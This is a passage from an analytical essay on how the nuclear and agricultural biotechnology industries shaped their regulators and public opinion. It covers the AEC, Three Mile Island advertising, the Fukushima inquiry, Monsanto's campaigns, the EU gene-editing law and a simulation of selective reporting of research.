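In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update of WASH-740. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* calls the request a major mistake. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences of an accident were worse. The AEC then hired a contractor to show how unlikely such accidents were. From the few years of reactor operation on record, the contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen at most once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year in a fleet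 of 1,000 reactors. This was an upper limit that reflected the scarcity of data, but the AEC could hardly use it to reassure anyone.

The AEC did not publish the update. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, the update estimated up to 45,000 deaths, and the AEC withheld it for eight years because it feared strengthening opposition to new plants. WISE says the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, obtained it through a freedom of information request in 1973. Congress had renewed the liability limit in 1965, before the new figures were public. The withheld study is good evidence of what the AEC wanted people to believe, but weaker evidence that publishing it would have led to a stricter rule, since WASH-740 itself had been public since 1957 and had not stopped the first Act.

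### Test results and the end of the AEC

By 1967 an AEC task force had concluded that in a large reactor a melted core might break through the containment building, the concrete shell meant to hold in radioactivity. Safety now depended on emergency systems that would flood an overheating core with water. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested this method on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model, without reaching the core.

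A real core is twelve feet long, and the model differed from a power reactor in other ways too, so the result proved little about actual plants. The result still worried the AEC, which tried to keep the tests from the public and withheld information even from its congressional overseers. In June 1971, within months of the tests, it issued interim requirements that would force some plants to run at lower power. When the tests became known, critics demanded that existing plants shut down. The AEC held hearings that filled 22,000 pages, in which its own experts disagreed with one another. The concealment did not delay the interim requirements, but because of it the agency lost much of the trust it still had.

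James Schlesinger, who took over as chairman that summer, told an industry audience that the AEC would no longer "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Congress abolished the agency in 1974 and gave safety regulation to the new NRC. Critics wanted a regulator that did not also promote nuclear power, and President Nixon wanted faster licensing after the Arab oil embargo. In 1979 a presidential commission still found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy" in the NRC.

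### Advertising after Three Mile Island

The presidential commission investigated the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half of a reactor core to melt. Very little radioactivity escaped, and studies over the next two decades found no rise in cancer attributable to it. But experts contradicted one another in public for days, and about 144,000 people left the area.

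The industry already had a trade association, the Atomic Industrial Forum, and in 1976 companies had campaigned against state ballot measures to restrict nuclear plants. After the accident, industry leaders decided that poor communication had made matters worse and paid for a new body, the U.S. Committee for Energy Awareness, later the U.S. Council for Energy Awareness. Its name, like a front group's, did not identify its backers, but it openly described itself as the industry's national communications organisation in professional publications such as *Public acceptance and USCEA*.

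Meadows (1987), a newspaper columnist critical of the industry, put the committee's budget at $17 million a year, against $120,000 for the coalition that environmental groups had formed to rebut it. Reactor makers and utilities funded the committee; Carolina Power and Light alone gave $880,004 in 1984. When members of Congress asked whether electricity customers were paying, which federal rules forbade, more than 60 utilities left the committee. One television advertisement said that nuclear power and coal would reduce America's bill for foreign oil. ABC and NBC suspended it after opponents complained that oil mainly fuels vehicles, not power stations.

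The committee measured its own results with unusual care. Bisconti (2021), in *How to Make Advertising about Nuclear Energy Effective*, describes the method she devised as its head of research. A panel of people answered questions about nuclear power, and the same people answered again after a period of advertising. Each then opened a sealed envelope with pictures of the advertisements and said which they remembered. The effect of the campaign was

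net change = change among those who remembered − change among those who did not

By this measure, $6.2 million of advertising in 1992 made 8,136,000 Americans more favourable, or about 76 cents a person. The method removes the effect of news that reached everyone, but not differences between people who notice nuclear advertisements and people who ignore them. Those who notice them may have been more likely to become favourable anyway. The same flaw affects the finding in Aduss and Bisconti's *Advertising as a communications tool* that, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, people who remembered the committee's earlier advertisements turned against nuclear power much less than others did.

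National polls are a rougher check. *Public opinion and nuclear energy* found that acceptance of a nearby plant had been falling since the early 1970s and dropped sharply after Three Mile Island. In *Public Opinion Factors Regarding Nuclear Power*, a study the Department of Energy supported in the early 1990s, Benson reports later gains but warns that question wording heavily influences the answers. The questions below differ, so the figures do not form a single trend.

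| Date | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| After March 1979 | In one survey, opponents of new plants outnumber supporters for the first time | Walker and Wellock |
| Mid-1981 | Supporters of further construction lead by 5 to 10 points | *Public opinion and nuclear energy* |
| 1984 | 35% rate plant safety high, 46% low | Bisconti (2021), in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* |
| May 1986, after Chernobyl | 78% oppose building more plants | Walker and Wellock |
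| 1990 | About two-thirds support nuclear power | Benson |
| About 1992 | About three-quarters support nuclear power | Benson |
| 2021 | 57% rate plant safety high, 19% low | Bisconti |

Opinion had begun to recover by 1981, two years before the national advertising started, and Chernobyl later reversed that recovery. The committee's account could explain the gains of the early 1990s, but so could several years without another accident.

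The committee became part of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's present trade body, which turned to environmental claims. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC in the 1960s, had already said that nuclear power looked "like Mr. Clean" beside coal. In 1998 the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's watchdog, found that the institute had not justified its claims that nuclear plants were environmentally clean. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission reached a similar view in 1999, citing the hot water that plants discharge and the unsolved problem of radioactive waste. They took no action, partly because advertisements aimed at policy debates have more free speech protection than advertisements for goods. Nuclear plants do emit almost no air pollution, so a claim limited to air pollution would have been sound.

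### Tighter rules and cancelled orders

While the advertisements ran, safety rules became stricter. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, required better training for operators, put at least two resident inspectors at every site and made utilities plan how to evacuate the area within ten miles of each plant. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978.

Orders for nuclear plants had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, counts more than 100 nuclear units cancelled between 1972 and 1983, and no new orders after 1978. About half of the cancellations came before the accident, according to the count in Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled*. The Office of Technology Assessment chapter gives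 two main reasons. Growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1 percent a year in the 1960s and early 1970s to 2.6 percent a year after 1973. The cost of a nuclear plant also rose more than fivefold after inflation, while the cost of a coal plant rose about threefold.

Advertising could not have made utilities buy power stations they did not need. The committee also had the more modest aim of keeping existing plants running, and most did stay open. But polls taken just after Three Mile Island, before the campaign began, already showed that the public did not want them closed.

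### The case against the regulators

Many supporters of nuclear power believe, with good evidence, that excessive regulation and opponents' messages did it far more damage than anything the industry said or failed to say. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity the rules allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. Two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory then calculated that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, it would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Most radiation experts thought this much too high, because it in effect assumed that the whole population lived at a plant's fence. The AEC nevertheless proposed in 1971 to cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public and undercut its critics.

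Delays also grew. A court ruled in 1971 that the AEC must study each plant's environmental effects, which added about two years to the decisions then pending. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence. The second, which was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, took thirteen.

Experts did not share the public's alarm about nuclear power. The Cato Institute's *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak* describes a 1983 survey in which 95 percent of outside experts supported nuclear power and 69 percent wanted to develop it rapidly. *Nuclear Cognition* (2022) argues that opponents, besides frightening people, taught the public to see all energy sources as either clean, small and natural or dirty, large and unnatural. Some opponents also had commercial motives. *Selling "Clean, Natural Gas" By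 Casting Doubt On Nuclear Energy*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, describes an advertisement by a heating-oil trade group against the Shoreham plant on Long Island.

It's hard to say how much of the collapse this explains, because regulation was one cause of the rising costs that deterred utilities. Rules that changed during construction probably ended some projects that would otherwise have been profitable. But utilities also cancelled coal plants, which were not subject to nuclear regulation, and slower demand would have reduced reactor orders under any rules. Expert support for the technology does not show which rules were excessive. The AEC's secrecy also gave opponents some of their best material. *Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's later history *Safe Enough?*, concludes that early regulators and companies misunderstood the technology's risks, and that the resulting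 mistakes deepened public mistrust.

### Japan and the Fukushima inquiry

Japan kept promotion and regulation together much longer. Until 2012 its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Utilities and officials told the public for decades that a severe accident could not happen in Japan, a belief the Japanese came to call the "safety myth". Ryu Honma, an advertising salesman turned critic of the industry, estimates that nine utilities spent about 2.4 trillion yen on promotion in the four decades before 2011.

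Some of the persuasion was fraudulent. In June 2011 managers at Kyushu Electric asked employees to pose as ordinary citizens and email a broadcast public meeting in support of restarting two reactors. Investigations then found that the safety agency had asked utilities to arrange friendly questions at public meetings in 2006 and 2007. In doing so, the agency went further than the AEC had when it withheld studies.

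On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO's) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, with legal power to demand documents. The commission interviewed more than a thousand people and reported in July 2012 that the accident was "clearly 'manmade'" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described this as regulatory capture and attributed it partly to the regulators' lack of expertise, which left them dependent on the companies they supervised.

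The inquiry commission documented specific rules that the industry had delayed or blocked. In 1993 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the operators to write the justification. After new earthquake guidelines came out in 2006, TEPCO was due to report on Fukushima Daiichi's earthquake resistance by June 2009, but it internally moved the date to January 2016. The utilities' federation pressed regulators to go slowly because new rules might interrupt operations and help people suing to close plants.

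According to the commission, regulators who had committed to the idea that the plants were safe hesitated to write new rules, since a new rule would imply that the old ones had left people in danger. Apart from its effect on voters, the persuasion campaign had thus made it harder for officials to correct mistakes.

This evidence nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, since it identifies the public interest, the departure from it and the industry's intent. It also shows when the delay occurred, which the tobacco archive seldom does. The commission could not show that a prompt earthquake review would have led to a sea wall or to generators on higher ground in time. Japanese courts have disagreed about how much TEPCO's leaders were to blame. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, but an appeal court reversed the order in 2025.

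Japan replaced its nuclear safety agency with a more independent regulator in 2012 and imposed much stricter rules. As in the United States, heavy spending on persuasion did not prevent tighter regulation after an accident. In Europe, anti-nuclear movements had already won over much of the public without an accident.

### Licensing, subsidies and the NRC up to 2026

The American industry did better with Congress and the NRC on matters that few voters followed. Congress has repeatedly renewed the Price-Anderson limit on liability, most recently in 2024, when it extended the limit to 2065. Under changes made since 1957, the owners of all reactors would contribute to a pool of about $16 billion after a serious accident, so the industry rather than the taxpayer would cover damage beyond what private insurance pays, up to that amount.

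The NRC changed its enforcement in the 1990s under pressure from industry and Congress. In 1994 several utilities hired the consultants Towers Perrin, who found that NRC inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41 percent of the plant employees they surveyed reported retribution for refusing such demands. In 1997 Congress's auditors made the opposite complaint, that the NRC tolerated declining safety at some plants. At a Senate hearing in July 1998 the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute called for clearer standards, and Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it based its oversight on risk and results.

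The NRC adopted such a system in 2000. It had been working on one before the threat, and consulted the industry closely on the design. This looks like reshaping, but a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists also praised the result. US plants ran about 60 percent of the time in the 1980s and were reaching 90 percent by 2000.

Licensing reform led to few new reactors. From 1989 the NRC offered a single licence for construction and operation, so that an owner would not finish a plant and then fail to get permission to run it. Congress added loan guarantees and tax incentives in 2005. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, but cheap shale gas, the recession and the Fukushima accident ended most of the plans. Only two of the 28 have entered service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. Their builders found that the single licence hindered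 them in one respect, because each of some 180 small design changes needed a formal amendment.

Reform has gone much further since then, as electricity demand has risen, partly because of data centres, and both parties have come to support nuclear power. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for developers of new reactor types and required the NRC to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. Since January 2025 the agency's mission statement has included "enabling the safe and secure use" of the technology. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development", set deadlines for licensing and ordered a wholesale revision of its rules within 18 months. The following month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson.

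More than 25 new rules were under way by July 2026. A licensing route for advanced reactors, which Congress had ordered in 2019, became final in March 2026. On 1 July the NRC proposed to replace the requirement that plants keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" with graded limits, while keeping the assumption that any dose may do some harm. The Nuclear Energy Institute had asked for a narrower change that would drop the old requirement only for new plants. Reviews have also become faster. The NRC finished its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower, a reactor developer, in 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule.

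Longstreth and colleagues want even faster licensing, but they warn that the AEC lost the public's confidence by promoting what it regulated, and that the NRC must remain visibly independent. They also object that a separate executive order stops the NRC from circulating draft rules before formally proposing them, and that the public then has only 30 days to comment on complicated texts. The industry plainly sought much of this programme, and a friendly president and Congress supplied the rest. To call it capture, critics would also have to show that the new rules protect the public less than the public would want, and few of those rules have yet governed a working reactor.

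## Biotechnology: archives and leaked records

Biologists were the first to ask for limits on genetic engineering, years before any company had a product to defend. Government files and interviews with participants document the debates of the 1970s well. The best evidence about the companies that later sold modified crops comes from retired executives and leaked memos. Lawsuits over the weedkiller glyphosate have since opened some of Monsanto's files, including emails about a ghostwritten safety review, but these have more to do with the weedkiller than with the regulation of modified crops.

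### Gene splicing and the bills of 1977

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which could cause cancer in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Biotechnology Food* (Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen 2001), the biologist Robert Pollack feared that the altered bacteria might spread cancer from person to person. Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and other leading biologists called for a voluntary worldwide pause on the experiments that worried them most.

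In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to replace the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these precautions into guidelines, which bound laboratories that took federal money but not private companies.

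The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted recombinant DNA research at Harvard for seven months before accepting the NIH guidelines in February 1977, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill to set up a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* adds that the commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

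By then new findings had convinced several of the scientists who first raised the alarm that the work was safe. The journalist Walter Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, described their "intensive effort" to head off the strictest provisions. Harvard hired a registered lobbyist and joined other universities in a group called "Friends of DNA". The group's lobbyists drafted their own bill, which would have stopped cities and states from setting stricter rules. One congressional aide called a later House bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form", according to Chira in *Playing to Win*. Harvard had just been through the Cambridge moratorium, and it wanted federal preemption for much the same reason as the cigarette companies.

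Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977, and the legislation died in a House committee. Factors besides lobbying contributed to its failure. The committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee shaping the bill were on bad terms, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), and a scientific meeting in 1977 had largely dismissed the fear that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could become dangerous.

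Historians disagree about how much the science mattered. In *Molecular Politics*, Wright uses archives and interviews to compare the United States with Britain, and argues that too much uncertainty remained for the findings alone to explain why both countries loosened their controls. Britain's advisory committee included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and from 1976 to 1978 British policy differed from American policy. After that, fear of foreign competition outweighed the unions' doubts and the two policies converged. The early difference suggests that the committee's membership mattered. The convergence is harder to interpret, because both countries were receiving evidence at the time that the bacteria were harmless. Sheldon Krimsky, who served on Cambridge's citizens' review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the scientists had already narrowed the debate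 to laboratory safety, leaving out wider questions about how people might use the technique.

The feared epidemics never came. In hundreds of experiments, researchers found that adding almost any gene to bacteria weakened them. Pollack himself concluded that the work was safe. Together, the precautions delayed the research by two or three years at most, according to LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee. His estimate appears in the foreword to a memoir by Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director at the time.

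Blocking the 1977 bills therefore probably did little harm, and it spared the field a licensing commission for a hazard that turned out to be ordinary. But the NIH guidelines stayed in force, and companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted their plans for large-scale production to the NIH's committee, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened without any rules. Nor could anyone in 1977 have been sure of the outcome. Unlike the tobacco companies, which denied a hazard while the evidence for it grew, the scientists turned against strict regulation after the evidence had become more reassuring.

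### Why Monsanto asked for regulation

In the 1980s companies began preparing modified organisms for use in open fields. In June 1986 the Reagan administration adopted the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which is still the basis of US policy. It created no new law or agency. The Department of Agriculture would check whether a modified plant might become a pest, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would handle pesticides, and the FDA food and medicines. Agencies were to judge a product by its characteristics rather than the technique that produced it, so gene splicing alone did not call for special scrutiny. The framework also shortened the review of some products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *5 Separate Agencies Remain but Review Period Speeded Up*.

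The old statutes could be an awkward fit for biotechnology. In 1987 Advanced Genetic Sciences wanted to spray crops with bacteria altered to protect them from frost. The EPA brought the bacteria under its authority by classifying them as a pesticide and frost as the pest. The agency's guidelines required the scientists to wear protective suits with respirators, and photographs of them spraying a California strawberry field caused alarm around the world.

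Monsanto, a chemical company that became the leader in modified crops, lobbied for federal rules before it had any to sell. Leonard Guarraia, one of four executives who visited Vice President George Bush in late 1986, told Eichenwald and colleagues, "We told him that we have to be regulated." The executives thought that government oversight would reassure consumers who might otherwise reject the products. Federal rules also made it less likely that Congress or the states would write harsher ones. Earlier, William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, had doubted that his agency should regulate field tests until Monsanto's executives raised the possibility of congressional hearings. Regulation can also favour large firms, which can handle the paperwork more easily. Richard Olney had made a similar case for regulation to the railroads in 1892.

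Eichenwald and colleagues conclude that Monsanto got whatever rules it wanted from three successive administrations. Henry Miller, who worked on biotechnology at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, agreed. But the visit to Bush came some months after the framework, so it cannot have produced it. The government also had its own reasons to act. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies `flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*, the young industry had warned of "regulatory quicksand", and a cabinet working group then spent two years on the problem, starting in the spring of 1984. The record supports the claim that the industry helped to shape the framework, but does not show that the rules would otherwise have been stricter.

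### The voluntary policy of 1992

At first, Monsanto planned to win over its critics slowly. Its draft strategy from October 1986 was to make environmental and consumer groups regular advisers and to seek endorsements in both parties' 1988 platforms. In the early 1990s, new managers, confident that science had settled the safety questions, dropped this approach and pressed the White House for lighter regulation.

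The industry got the policy it wanted in May 1992, when Vice President Dan Quayle announced that genetically modified foods would receive the same oversight as other foods. Companies would decide whether to test them, and the FDA would not require labels. Several FDA scientists had objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, called the assumption that gene transfer had no worrying unintended effects "the industry's pet idea" and wrote that no data supported it. The head of the agency's veterinary centre wanted a government review of each food before sale.

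By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this comes closer to capture than the 1986 framework did, because officials overrode their own experts in the industry's favor. It is hard to show that the policy harmed the public interest on safety, since no known illness has followed from it. The case for harm is stronger when it comes to consumers' wish to know what they were eating.

The victory may have hurt the industry. Jeremy Rifkin, its best-known American opponent, launched a "pure food campaign" within weeks, and small groups in more than 30 countries joined. Rifkin said later that mandatory tests and labels would have made opposition harder to mobilise. Former Monsanto executives agreed, but most of those who talked to Eichenwald and colleagues had designed the strategy their successors abandoned, so they had reason to think it would have worked. Rifkin had already been fighting genetic engineering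 for more than ten years, and it is very unlikely that a label would have stopped him.

### Monsanto in Britain, 1998

American genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people who ate beef. Ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, and many people no longer trusted such assurances.

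In the summer of 1998 Monsanto spent £1 million on newspaper advertisements in Britain, aimed at what its pollster called "elite networks". Marketing Week's *Monsanto ad to face ASA investigation* reported that the advertisements set out the safety and benefits of modified foods and invited readers to contact opposing organisations for another opinion. Environmental groups complained to the Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's watchdog, which ruled against the company in August 1999.

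The most important ruling concerned a claim that Monsanto had carried out rigorous safety tests throughout its 20-year history in biotechnology. The watchdog's scientific advisers found that before 1983 the company had developed the techniques but had not studied their effects on people and the environment, according to The Independent's *Watchdog tells Monsanto to stop making GM safety claim*. The watchdog also objected that readers might think the benefits of a modified tomato were proven, although regulators had not fully assessed its risks. Monsanto (1999) acknowledged four upheld complaints, denied any intention to mislead, and apologised. Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto ads make complaints top 10* (2000) gives the number as 81, probably because it counted the people who complained rather than the separate points at issue.

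The company had also withdrawn an advertisement that quoted Ben Gill, the president of the National Farmers' Union. Gill had spoken of biotechnology's potential for farmers. Monsanto added the word "greatest" to his sentence and left out part of it, Tasker (1998) reported in *Gill's fury at Monsanto ad*.

Monsanto's own research found that the campaign had failed. In November 1998 Greenpeace obtained an analysis by Stan Greenberg, who had also polled for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. He wrote that the collapse of public support had "overwhelmed" the advertising, according to McCarthy (1998), in *Public rejects genetically modified food*. Another passage, which The Irish Times' *Genetic crop giants begin to feel the frost in Europe* quotes, reads, "We keep thinking that we have reached the low point". Newspapers published several figures from the research:

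| When | Britons who found modified food unacceptable or opposed it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | 38% | BioWorld |
| Before the summer campaign of 1998 | 44% | The Independent's *It's hard to swallow* |
| September 1998 | 51% | BioWorld and The Independent |

Greenberg's analysis deserves more trust than most reports by a company's consultants, because a consultant has little to gain from telling a client that its money achieved nothing. But it cannot show that the advertisements backfired, because opinion was already moving against modified food before they appeared, and the company polled no comparison group that had not seen them. Other events that summer pushed opinion the same way. In June Prince Charles attacked the technology in a national newspaper, and Monbiot (1998) observed in *Counter Spun* that this led almost every news outlet in Britain to take the dangers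 seriously. In August the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats, a claim that other scientists strongly disputed. The advertisements may have slightly slowed the fall in support, or they may have hastened it by reminding people of something they disliked.

Another leaked Monsanto document, an internal report from 2000, shows the company focusing on experts instead of the public. Staff took credit for helping to get "key internationally recognized scientific experts" nominated to a United Nations consultation on food safety, whose conclusions the report describes as very supportive of the technology. CorpWatch's *Leaked Monsanto Report Reveals Plan to Push GM Foods* reproduces the passage. It shows that Monsanto tried to influence who sat on the panel, but the experts may already have held those views, as most specialists did.

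### The European halt on approvals

The European Union approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. National governments brought about this halt without a law, by declining to vote for approvals. In June 1999 France, Denmark, Italy, Greece and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and approved a type of sweetcorn the following year. The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

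The industry therefore failed with both the public and governments in Europe. Its position in the United States had been much stronger because it had helped write the rules there before most people had heard of the technology. In Europe, its campaign faced an opposition that had already formed. Monsanto had powerful allies, including the British and American governments, but American officials probably made matters worse by disparaging European worries in trade talks. Earle Harbison, who had led Monsanto's earlier strategy, said of Europeans, "You can't put a gun to their head."

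### American advertising from 2000

The companies then tried to prevent the same thing at home. In April 2000 Monsanto, DuPont, Dow and four other firms, with their trade association, launched the Council for Biotechnology Information, which reportedly had about $50 million for its first year. Its television commercials emphasised what the technology could do for farmers and poor countries. One example was "golden rice", engineered to supply vitamin A to malnourished children. Gordon Conway, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had paid for much of the research, complained in 2001 that the publicity had gone too far, and farmers had no golden rice to plant for another two decades.

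The advertising started at a bad time for the industry, because that autumn manufacturers recalled taco shells containing StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had approved only for animal feed. In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling a modified food, which they had so far done voluntarily. The FDA never finalized the rule. The rule's defenders admitted that it would have changed little in practice, so the outcome is weak evidence about the industry's power.

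Surveys for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology found that opposition to genetically modified food fell from 58 percent of Americans in 2001 to 46 percent in 2006, while support stayed at about a quarter. The drop could reflect the advertising, or years of eating the food without apparent harm. Food company officials told Eichenwald and colleagues that the campaign had come ten years too late. By then, however, more than half of American grocery products contained modified ingredients, so the companies needed people to keep accepting them, which is easier than persuading people to accept something new.

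### Were the companies right about safety?

*Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a report by a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, is the best single source on whether foods from modified crops are safe. Drawing on more than 900 publications, the committee found no substantiated evidence that these foods were less safe than others. It compared long-term health records in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten them since the mid-1990s, with records in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less of them. Rates of cancer, obesity, diabetes and other illnesses showed no difference that modified food could explain. The committee acknowledged that subtle or slow effects are hard to detect in any food.

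Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the committee's 20 members had financial ties to the industry that the report did not disclose. The Academies defended the committee. The complaint is a good reason to look for evidence that companies did not pay for, and some exists. In a two-year study funded by the EU, Steinberg and colleagues (2019) found no harm in rats that ate a modified maize. Gilles-Éric Séralini had earlier linked the same maize to tumours, but the journal retracted his paper in 2013. Pellegrino and colleagues (2018) pooled 21 years of field trials and found lower levels of fungal toxins in modified maize than in ordinary maize.

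Some claims in the advertisements have held up less well. The National Academies found no sign that the crops had sped up the growth of US national yields. They also described the spread of glyphosate-resistant weeds, after farmers had relied too heavily on the chemical, as a major agricultural problem.

A campaign can mislead people even when its conclusion is mostly true. Monsanto misstated how long it had tested its crops, but later research has supported its view that they are as safe to eat as other crops. The tobacco companies misled the public and were also wrong about the hazard. Feeding studies and health records are better evidence of the food's safety than the British watchdog's ruling, which is evidence about Monsanto's honesty.

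### Europe's new rules for gene-edited plants

Gene editing can change a few letters of a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms, which predates these methods. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed new rules in July 2023. The Parliament and the member states adopted them on 17 June 2026, and they will apply from 17 July 2028.

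The law divides plants into two categories, as the official summary, the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), explains:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic change | Limited, and possible through conventional breeding | More extensive or complex |
| Safety assessment | None, once officials have verified the category | Full assessment and authorisation |
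| Labels | On seed bags | On products throughout the supply chain |
| National limits on growing | No | Allowed |

Organic farmers may use neither. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change.

The industry wanted most of this, and its lobbying is better documented than usual because campaign groups obtained its letters through freedom of information requests. A draft of the Commission's proposal that leaked on 15 June 2023 included a limit on herbicide-tolerant plants. Over the next three weeks, Euroseeds and CropLife Europe, whose members include Bayer, BASF, Corteva and Syngenta, lobbied against it. The published proposal left the limit out, according to GMWatch, a group that opposes modified crops, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bayer, BASF lobby pushed to scrap safety rules on new GM crops*.

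The timing suggests that the industry probably influenced the Commission's text, but letters to the Commission do not show why its officials changed it. The industry's success did not last. Parliament insisted on excluding herbicide-tolerant plants from category 1 and extended the exclusion to plants that produce insecticides, and the final law kept both exclusions. Judging the industry's influence from the 2023 proposal alone would therefore overstate it.

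The industry did better on patents. In 2024 Parliament voted to ban patents on gene-edited plants because small breeders feared that large companies would control the seeds. Industry groups offered voluntary licensing instead, according to GMWatch's *European Parliament vote to deregulate new GMOs*. The final law contains no ban. It has a voluntary code of conduct, requires applicants to declare relevant patents, and promises a study of the patents' effects. This outcome looks like reshaping and resembles the voluntary substitutes that Savell and colleagues found in the tobacco industry's campaigns. Governments also had another reason to avoid a ban, because European patents rest on a separate treaty that the EU cannot change alone.

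Other evidence of industry influence is weaker. *MEPs approached by industry to deregulate GMOs/NGTs* (Noisette, 2026) counted 59 recorded meetings between members of Parliament and supporters of looser rules, against 23 with opponents. But the register is incomplete, and a meeting does not prove that anybody changed their mind. Friends of the Earth Europe found that a 2022 Commission consultation resembled an internal Euroseeds document (Agence Europe, *New GMOs and possible deregulation in EU*). That could be because both drew on the EU's food safety agency, which had concluded in 2020 that the simplest forms of gene editing posed no new hazards compared with conventional breeding. Many university scientists had also campaigned for looser rules since the 2018 ruling.

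The Commission still has to write the technical rules officials will use to decide whether a plant belongs in category 1. It collected comments on them from 31 August to 28 September 2026. On 23 September the EU's courts published two challenges to the law, one from the Slovak government and the other led by a German association of organic plant breeders, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

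## How company-funded research changes the evidence

Governments base safety rules largely on research, and companies pay for much of that research or carry it out themselves. A company can mislead regulators with faked results, or with honest ones if regulators see only some of the studies.

### How honest studies can mislead

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer simulation of the tobacco companies' research strategy, because it is unclear from the historical record whether the strategy worked. Smoking was common even among doctors and legislators, and the companies gave money to politicians, so the law might have changed slowly even without this strategy.

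The simulated scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment that succeeds half the time and a new one that is slightly better, though none of them knows this. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in the new treatment. Those who think it is probably better try it on some patients, while the others stay with the old one, which produces no new evidence. The scientists share results with their neighbours and revise their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In most runs, they all end up more than 99 percent sure that the new treatment is better.

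Policymakers in the model start out sceptical of the new treatment. They run no tests themselves, but listen to some of the scientists and update their beliefs by the same rule. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse. The tobacco industry's research committee did much the same in 1954, when it sent a pamphlet stressing favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers.

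Suppose the new treatment succeeds 60 percent of the time, and people know only that its rate is either 60 or 40 percent. Each success then multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with s successes and f failures therefore changes the odds by a factor of

1.5^(s − f)

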